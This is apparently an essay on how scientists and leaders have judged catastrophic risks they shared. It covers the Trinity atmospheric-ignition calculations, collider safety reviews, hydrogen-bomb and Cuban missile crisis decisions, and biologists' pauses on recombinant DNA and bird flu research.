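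The flash at Trinity lasted longer than some witnesses expected. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of wartime science, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. The physicist Emilio Segrè's confidence also wavered briefly, according to Science Musings (1992). Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind, because he was worrying about whether a part he had helped design would work. Conant and Segrè feared for their own lives and everyone else's only after the detonation, when their fear could no longer affect the decision to test.

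### Heat gained and heat lost

A fire spreads if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air. They compared the energy that fusion would release in a newly heated region with the energy the region would lose, and called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

Above 1, the reaction dies out. Below 1, it could spread.

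The gain comes from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. When two of them fuse, they can rearrange into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). The average gain per nucleus is

½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is the speed at which they approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Every nitrogen nucleus carries seven positive charges, so they repel each other, and at low temperatures hardly any get close enough to fuse.

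Nobody had measured the cross section σ for nitrogen, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they touched, which made σ about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They credited every reaction with the full 17.7 MeV, although some would release less. They also assumed at first that all this energy stayed where it was released.

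The energy loss comes mainly from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent enough for these X-rays to escape. A region large enough to trap them would not burn either, because the radiation would absorb far more energy than fusion could supply. The energy held by trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so doubling the temperature takes 16 times as much energy. Serber recounts that Bethe had used this point against Teller's hydrogen bomb in 1942.

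The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this disquieting. If nitrogen's true cross section had been 3.5 barns instead of 2, and nothing else had changed, the gain would have exceeded the loss at that temperature.

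No bomb could have heated enough air to anything like 10 MeV. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, since in a smaller one the fast particles would escape before giving up much of their energy. A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone would need

4 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV

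A kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits. The bomb would therefore have to split more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium, even if all its energy heated this air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of the energy would.

The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Its yield of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT means that about one kilogram split. The bomb therefore fell short of igniting the atmosphere by a factor of more than a million, or more than a hundred million if only 1% of the energy counts. This margin was far larger than the physicists' errors about the bomb itself. Before the test, Bethe guessed a yield of 8,000 tons and Oppenheimer 300, according to Science Musings. Oppenheimer's guess erred in the dangerous direction, but it was too low only by a factor of nearly 70.

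Konopinski, Marvin and Teller identified a further safeguard for much larger bombs. X-rays crossing a big enough region of hot air would pick up still more energy from the electrons and carry it away, so a reaction would die out within a few hundred metres. Yet they ended less confidently than they had begun. They wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might still be possible, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. Because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

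The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei, between oxygen nuclei and in similar reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the work, recalled that nobody told them directly why the results mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. The measurements still had a purpose because the United States was by then preparing hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb.

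It was wise to assume the worst, because the same physicists badly misjudged other fusion reactions. In 1942 they thought deuterium might be easy to ignite and concluded that one design for a hydrogen bomb "can be guaranteed to work", but building a hydrogen bomb took ten years. They also underestimated how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. When a team at Purdue University measured this in 1943, Bethe at first did not believe the result. Later measurements at Los Alamos put the rate at a hundred times that of deuterium alone. Chadwick and colleagues describe both surprises. Bethe's certainty about nitrogen would have been weak evidence without a calculation that allowed for such surprises.

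### Compton's three in a million

Compton gave the best-known account of how much risk was acceptable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he called ignition the ultimate catastrophe and said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of ignition proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter, but Kent and Nautilus both give three in a million.

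The figure almost certainly did not come from a calculation. The 1946 report contains no probability of ignition and nothing that could be used to derive one. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague, and Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had blamed Buck instead, saying she had completely misunderstood Compton.

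Compton may not even have said it. Nautilus points out that many of his quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Kent replies that Compton never corrected Buck, although the article made him look willing to gamble with humanity. Compton lived until 1962, so he had time to do so. Kent's inference is reasonable, but it suggests only that Compton found the number acceptable in 1959, not that he had used it as a rule in 1942.

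Suppose Compton did set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed well over 20,000 people on an average day. Someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war by even one day could therefore defend the limit, as long as he counted only people then alive. The limit would be much harder to defend if he included everyone who might have been born later. The date of the test also makes it harder to defend, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945 and slavery under the Nazis was no longer the alternative.

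A three-in-a-million chance of dying is smaller than many risks that people accept without thinking. If Compton had considered only his own survival, he could have approved a much larger risk. He reportedly feared "drawing the final curtain on mankind", so concern for other people explains his limit better than his own exposure does.

### Who was told and who could have stopped the test

Bethe, Teller, Oppenheimer and Compton all knew of the question in 1942, and Groves had heard of it by the time of the test. Serber does not say who read the document that reached Washington. As far as is known, nobody asked President Roosevelt or President Truman to decide whether the calculations were good enough. Nearly all of the few people who could have judged them were working on the bomb.

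Compton could have argued for stopping in 1942, when Oppenheimer worked under him. By 1945 the decision belonged to Oppenheimer and Groves, and above them to the president. Carr shows that they were in a hurry, because the government wanted Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which was due to begin as the test took place. A junior physicist with doubts could have refused to take part, but he would hardly have been safer, since the test would have gone ahead without him.

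The same people took more practical precautions against fallout, which threatened only New Mexico. In May 1945 they detonated about 100 tons of TNT containing radioactive material to learn how fallout might spread. About 98% of the material went up into the sky, much more than they had predicted. They also kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people nearby, and wrote a cover story about an exploding ammunition dump. The trial explosion let them learn from a wrong prediction about fallout, but no such trial was possible for the ignition of the atmosphere, so they had to rely on the calculation.

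Ordinary accountability did not apply either, because an error that ignited the atmosphere would have left no one to investigate it. A colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check some of the arithmetic. In the University of Seville's *Sorcerer's Apprentices*, Hamming recalls pacing the corridor afterwards, worried that he was helping to risk all known life without understanding the physics. A friend told him not to worry, because nobody would ever blame him.

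The physicists did at least raise the question themselves and assign it to some of their best people. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with this and doubts that every team would have done the same. But he notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb were susceptible to motivated thinking. He also questions whether one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else. The physicists showed restraint, as this report uses the term, by studying the danger first. However, the study required little sacrifice and gave the answer they wanted, so it cannot show whether they would have given up the bomb if Bethe's calculations had given a different result.

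German scientists faced a version of the same question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might escape control, and did not get a definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star, but joked that he would not live to see it. According to Nautilus, Germany failed to pursue the bomb seriously because its physicists doubted that they could build one in time, not because of this danger.

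The first objection from a distinguished outsider came after Trinity. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the coming tests at Bikini. One of the bombs was to explode underwater, and Bridgman wondered whether it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He also feared that the public might turn against science if it learned how thin the reasoning was.

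Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything. The letter may have prompted the 1946 report, which discusses hydrogen in steam rising from the ocean. But the report is dated 14 August, after the underwater bomb exploded on 25 July.

### The collider reviews

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at very high energy. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Public concern led two groups of physicists (Busza and colleagues, and Dar and colleagues) to review the danger.

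Both groups had theoretical reasons to think that such particles do not exist. They also had evidence that Bethe had lacked, because similar collisions had already occurred in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Dar and colleagues made a similar argument from the fact that stars are not constantly being destroyed. Each group used this evidence to calculate the highest chance of catastrophe consistent with astronomical observations. Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population at the time, about six billion.

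| Review | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their result safe and stringent. Kent replied that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone, which also averages 120 deaths, is at least as bad because people generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

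Busza and colleagues were even more relaxed in their first version, where the limits on the risk were ten times weaker, as high as 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed such judgments and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

These physicists shared the danger, but each may have judged it as he would a risk to himself alone. Kent notes that 2 in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark, which hardly anyone worries about. Someone who thinks only of his own life can reasonably ignore a risk that small, even when it adds up to 120 expected deaths among six billion people. This illustrates Grace's point about extinction, that sharing a danger gives each person a reason to count only his own death.

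Kent's figures are upper limits, and he accepts that the true risk may have been zero. He bases his own standard on British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing a few people. Scaled up to the world's population, this gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, before he counts future generations. Critics could reply that research also saves lives, or that asteroids already pose a greater danger. Kent takes the first reply seriously but says it would justify accepting the risk, not calling it negligible. More practically, he proposes agreeing on an acceptable limit before an experiment is planned and including experts who have no stake in it.

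### When the safety argument may be wrong

A very small calculated risk is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this precise in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Scientists usually report only this number. Suppose it is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The last part of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total, whereas finding mistakes in the argument could.

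Ord's example of such a mistake comes from the same laboratory. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that contained two forms of lithium. Its scientists assumed that one, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it released more energy than the other, and the explosion was three times the five megatons they had predicted. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion by then. One error is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but this one came from overlooking a reaction, and the same kind of oversight could have undermined the case that the atmosphere would not ignite.

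The ignition argument was better protected against error than the Bravo prediction because it did not depend on a single assumption. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been wrong about how readily nitrogen fuses, the bomb would still have been far too small to heat enough air to 10 MeV. In the formula, this lowers the chance of catastrophe if part of the argument fails. It does less to protect against a mistake nobody has thought of. For that reason, Ord would have had a second team of physicists study the problem independently and a "red team" make the best case for not going ahead. Either would have taken a few people away from work on the bomb for a while, and could have been done in secret.

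## Nuclear arms: going on because a rival might

The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they could not rule out a later nuclear war that would kill them and their families. Many had taken up the work because they feared that an enemy would otherwise get the weapon first and do worse with it. This race reasoning can be sound, because if a rival will go ahead regardless, stopping may leave a person in as much danger as before, or more. The American decisions to finish the atomic bomb and to develop the hydrogen bomb show how carefully people who stood to share the destruction checked whether a rival would go ahead. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders who already had the weapons had to decide how close to war they would go.

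### After Germany dropped out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, wanted a bomb that could deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it was clear by the end of that year that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race.

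Rotblat had no chance to persuade others to follow him. Security agents had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily refuted the accusation, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat learned from other conversations why colleagues had stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether their predictions would come true, and wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. None of these motives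 depended on a rival, so the project continued after the fear that had started it had passed.

Rotblat was describing other people's motives about forty years later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons. But Hans Bethe, who had stayed, told a government hearing in 1954 that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his testimony.

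Fear for their own lives gave the Manhattan Project scientists little reason to stop in 1944, because no enemy was close to having a bomb. The danger would come years later from an arms race, which some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory foresaw. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that everyone who knew the subject lived with a vision of "sudden destruction visited on our own country". It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

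Franck and his colleagues recommended first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, but they did not propose to stop making bombs. If international control looked unlikely, they wanted to postpone even the demonstration so that the United States could extend its lead before the arms race began. The only other protection they could suggest was scattering the people and industry of the big cities so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), they failed to persuade the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, or his advisers, who included Oppenheimer.

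The day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 others at Chicago asked President Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), to rule out using the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed, public surrender terms. They accepted that the United States might then have to use it. Colleagues who feared for their careers may have had good reason. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", and Gene Dannen infers in his notes on the petition that they used these lists to retaliate.

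### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Americans who argued for new weapons on the grounds that a rival might build them could point to a real rival. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, urged an intensive effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and other prominent physicists campaigned for it too. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice.

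Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers could ignite it, they could make it as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. None of the eight supported a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, said that nobody should ever build it, because it might become a weapon of genocide and the radioactivity from even a few such bombs could have global effects. They also wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from starting their own, and that if the Russians used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply.

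Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

The advisers knew how to build weapons, yet they recommended giving up the hydrogen bomb altogether, and their language shows that they were thinking of human survival. But they did not think they were giving up much security. In the same report they asked for more fissionable material and a greater effort to make battlefield atomic bombs. Conant also feared that the hydrogen bomb would distract the country from rebuilding its conventional forces.

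The commission itself split three to two against development, with its chairman, Lilienthal, in the majority. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the commission's memorandum to Truman, warned that perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the Earth's atmosphere. It added that enemies might deliver very large ones by ship, which could leave the United States more vulnerable than Russia. Henry Smyth, who also opposed development, pointed out that the president could more easily reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

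Gordon Dean put the opposing case in the same memorandum. He argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of friends in Western Europe, without improving Soviet behaviour. He added that a bomb that could obliterate Moscow might make Soviet leaders postpone a war. But Dean and Strauss wanted Truman to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb only if that failed or seemed impossible.

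### Seven minutes with Truman

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, published the fullest assessment of the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked Oppenheimer and Conant why the Soviet Union should follow an American example. Bundy thought they never gave a solid reason.

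On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense took Truman their recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which Lilienthal had reluctantly accepted. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." The wording comes from one of Acheson's assistants, who probably heard it from him soon afterwards.

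Truman's question was too narrow to justify his answer. A country that can build a weapon may choose not to, or may agree to give it up if its rival does the same. Truman also needed to know how much danger the United States would face if it came second. He promised in his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) that work would continue until the world had a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy. According to Bundy, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

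Exposure to the risk cannot explain why the Americans disagreed, since a nuclear war would have threatened Strauss and Teller as much as Lilienthal and Oppenheimer. They could have agreed on how bad that war would be (L in the earlier inequality) and still disagreed about how much holding back would reduce the chance of war (p − q).

### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

In June 1948, 19 months before Truman's decision, the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm began work on a hydrogen bomb with a group that included Andrei Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* says that Soviet leaders added this group to an existing team because they had received detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for them at Los Alamos, and took it as proof that the Americans were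 making an intensive effort.

Soviet leaders expanded their programme partly because they overestimated American progress. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, describes American work in those years as theoretical studies, one of which had slowed because nobody could see how to ignite the design. The Americans had earlier expanded their own programme partly because they overestimated Germany's. Competitors in a race are especially prone to this mistake because they keep their work secret from each other, and underestimating a rival seems more dangerous than overestimating it.

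Sakharov later wrote that if the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb, Soviet leaders would have seen this as either a trick or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it in both cases (quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*). He was a young physicist in 1950 and did not advise Stalin on policy, but he had no reason to flatter the Soviet government, which had persecuted him. His opinion and the date of the programme make it likely that Stalin would have ignored a one-sided American renunciation.

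It is weaker evidence about the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, under which the United States would have held back only if the Soviet Union did too. Nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, so a test ban would have been a real obstacle, and each country could have watched for the other's explosions from outside. The Soviet government did not order its designers to prepare a bomb for testing until early 1950, around the time of Truman's announcement. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but regrets that nobody presented this one. He admits that hindsight helped him work out the details, and he does not claim that Stalin would have readily agreed.

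The United States could probably have risked trying restraint. In November 1952 it tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which yielded about ten megatons but was too cumbersome to use as a weapon. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a bomb that an aircraft could carry. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its yield at almost half a megaton. Strauss believed that if the Americans had waited for that test before starting work on their own bomb, they might never have had time to catch up.

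York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked through this possibility in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He assumed that the United States did nothing until August 1953 and then worked at the speed it actually managed after 1950. In that case, it would have exploded its first full-scale device in the spring of 1956. Goncharov dates Soviet equality with the real American programme to 1955, so the Americans would have been behind for perhaps a year. They would still have been well armed, because they already had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. In November 1952 they had also tested an atomic bomb with no hydrogen fuel that yielded several hundred kilotons, roughly as much as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

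Bundy accepts York's technical case but disagrees with him about the politics. He argues that a president who held back and then saw the Soviet Union succeed would have suffered terrible political damage. This risk of personal ruin was also a form of exposure, and it pushed Truman towards building. A nuclear war might never happen, whereas voters and senators would punish him within a few years for falling behind.

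### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Theodore Sorensen, a close aide to Kennedy, later reported that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians and gives an estimate of 100 million deaths if war had broken out. These odds were a matter of judgment, but taken at face value they imply 33 to 50 million expected deaths. One in three is also more than 100,000 times the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton would supposedly accept.

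Kennedy did hold back in one important respect. Most of his advisers had pressed him to bomb the missile sites and then invade, according to Sorensen, but he ordered a naval blockade and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to respond. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him this was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", as Time recounts, and assured him that the Soviet Union would not respond to an attack on Cuba. A nuclear war would have endangered both men, but they disagreed about which course was more likely to cause one.

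Even so, Kennedy went much closer to war than survival alone required. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued at the first meeting that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, because Soviet missiles could already reach the United States. Kennedy could have left them there, though that would have done him serious political damage. A chapter titled *The Cuban Missile Crisis* condemns him for going to the brink without sufficient reason. Here too, his defenders can argue that holding back would not have made people safer, because giving way might have encouraged Khrushchev to risk a worse confrontation, perhaps over Berlin.

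As the danger grew, both leaders gave ground. On 27 October Kennedy's brother Robert secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet missiles left Cuba. The journalist Michael Dobbs, in an interview for WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008), concludes that by then Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side" and that the real risk came from chance events. On 27 October alone, a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, another strayed over the Soviet Union, and the US Navy forced a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear weapon to the surface.

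Kennedy's advisers also misjudged what an invasion of Cuba would involve. Decades later, Russian veterans of the crisis revealed that Soviet forces there had nine short-range nuclear missiles to use against invaders. According to the Harvard Gazette, their commanders could fire the missiles without further orders from Moscow, though historians dispute how far that authority went. The advisers who recommended invading would have been in danger themselves in a wider war, but they did not know how likely their plan was to start one.

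Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, sent Khrushchev a telegram urging him to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba, even though Castro would have been among the first to die in a nuclear war. He expected an invasion to destroy his government anyway, so the threat of death gave him little reason for restraint.

### Deterrence and the near misses

Supporters of nuclear deterrence see the period since 1945 as evidence that shared danger makes people careful. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had none to use in return. No country has used one in war since, although rivals have gone through many crises and some have lost wars. Winston Churchill suggested in 1955 that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror", and the abstract of *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* credits nuclear parity between the superpowers with bringing stability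 and peace. The settlement in Cuba fits this view, since two hostile leaders compromised when war seemed close. Conant had thought earlier that no sane person would advocate using the bomb once the Russians had one too.

This is probably the best evidence that shared exposure restrains powerful people. It isn't conclusive, because the United States also refrained from using the bomb between 1945 and 1949, when nobody could retaliate, so moral revulsion or a lack of reasons to use it may explain part of the record. Fear has mainly restrained leaders from firing weapons, rather than from building them. Deterrence gave them a reason to build more, since each side wanted to be sure it could retaliate. But building a misaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

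Critics of deterrence reply that the world has been lucky. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still be about 46%. Peace so far therefore rules out a very high yearly risk, but not one that would be intolerable over a century. The near misses suggest that the risk was not negligible, and fear of death offers limited protection against accidents such as a pilot losing his way. Supporters can answer that frightened leaders kept such incidents from escalating. In October 1962, for example, Kennedy did not retaliate when a US spy plane was shot down over Cuba.

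Leaders were also less exposed than the people they governed. By the early 1960s the American government had prepared bunkers in the mountains outside Washington for the president and senior officials, and another beneath a hotel in West Virginia for Congress. Most citizens had no better shelter than a basement. The bunkers could not guarantee survival, since a leader might not reach one in time and a large bomb might destroy it. But a leader with a bunker could order a nuclear attack and expect to outlive most of the people it endangered. He would still have lost his country, and perhaps friends and family left outside, so he had reasons to avoid a war even if the bunker made him less afraid of dying.

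## Biologists who stopped: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

The physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb could not prevent it, but biologists in three fields have halted their own research because it might start an epidemic or something worse. An escaped pathogen usually reaches laboratory workers first, so these biologists would probably have been among the first people infected, which makes these the best cases for the self-preservation argument. But they may also have stopped because they were concerned for the public, feared that governments would intervene, or had little to give up.

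### Berg's halted experiment

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University and began preparing to put genes from SV40, a tumour-causing virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, making them easier to study. DNA that joins genes from different sources is called recombinant DNA. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria carrying tumour genes might spread among people. He telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack thought there would be "a real disaster" if one of the viruses researchers were handling turned out to cause cancer in humans.

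Berg saw no reason for alarm at first. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he knew that many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without falling ill, and that some early polio vaccine had contained it without apparent harm. The first person to worry about the new bacteria came from another laboratory, although Berg and his staff would have been closest to them.

Berg suspended the work that winter because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) adds that in 1971 Berg visited NIH laboratories dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases during their research. In January 1973 he organized a conference on such hazards at Asilomar, on the California coast. He told the participants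 that failing to investigate the hazards would mean playing "Russian roulette" with their own health and the health of people who relied on their judgment. Francis Black of Yale disagreed, arguing that even if five or ten people died, the lives saved by cancer research might outweigh those deaths.

Berg's own safety was therefore one of his stated reasons, but probably not the main one. His laboratory went on working with SV40 itself, and he gave up only the experiments that might have created something new that could spread. When he had his staff's blood tested, all of them had antibodies to the virus, which showed they had been exposed, though none was ill.

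Mertz had dropped the project before Berg did, and for different reasons. She had taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covered possible abuses of genetic engineering, and she thought society should decide whether to use such discoveries. In 1972 she helped find a much easier way of joining DNA from different sources. When someone asked at a meeting that August whether she had put her hybrid molecules into *E. coli*, she replied that she had sterilized them instead.

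### The moratorium and the Asilomar rules

Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the new method in 1973 to join pieces of bacterial DNA, which *E. coli* then copied. Later that year they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, did the same with frog DNA. Biologists who heard Boyer describe the first experiments at a meeting worried about where the technique might lead. At their request, the meeting's chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about possible hazards to laboratory workers and the public, and the academy asked Berg for advice.

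On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics that they did not already resist, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and concluded that the research should resume under strict rules, though some prominent participants objected.

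David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar meeting, excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of the technique from the agenda. Those dangers would have fallen mostly on other people, whereas an escaped bacterium might have infected anyone in the room. A defender of the self-preservation argument could infer that the scientists took most seriously the danger that threatened them. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, instead explain that the organizers had little time and thought human applications were still too speculative. They say that the main aim was to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment, but do not say which came first.

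The NIH rules, issued in July 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, a precaution called biological containment, which had three levels. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so roughly 10,000 might survive a spill of that size, which is why the physical barriers still mattered.

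The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978. By then biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria were unlikely to make working proteins from those genes. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Most of these experiments no longer needed regulation, and good high schools were teaching them.

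Legislators proposed various controls during the 1970s, but none became law. Berg and Singer count this among the benefits of scientists' caution. The wish to avoid legislation may have helped keep the rules in force, but it does not explain why Berg stopped in 1971, when few people outside his field knew what he was doing.

### The bird flu pause

Fear of regulation better explains why flu researchers paused their work forty years later. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had each produced altered bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough guide to how flu spreads in people. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key details from the two teams' papers. On 20 January 2012, while the dispute continued, 39 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in such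 work. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, noted that biomedical research in the United States had been suspended only once before, over recombinant DNA.

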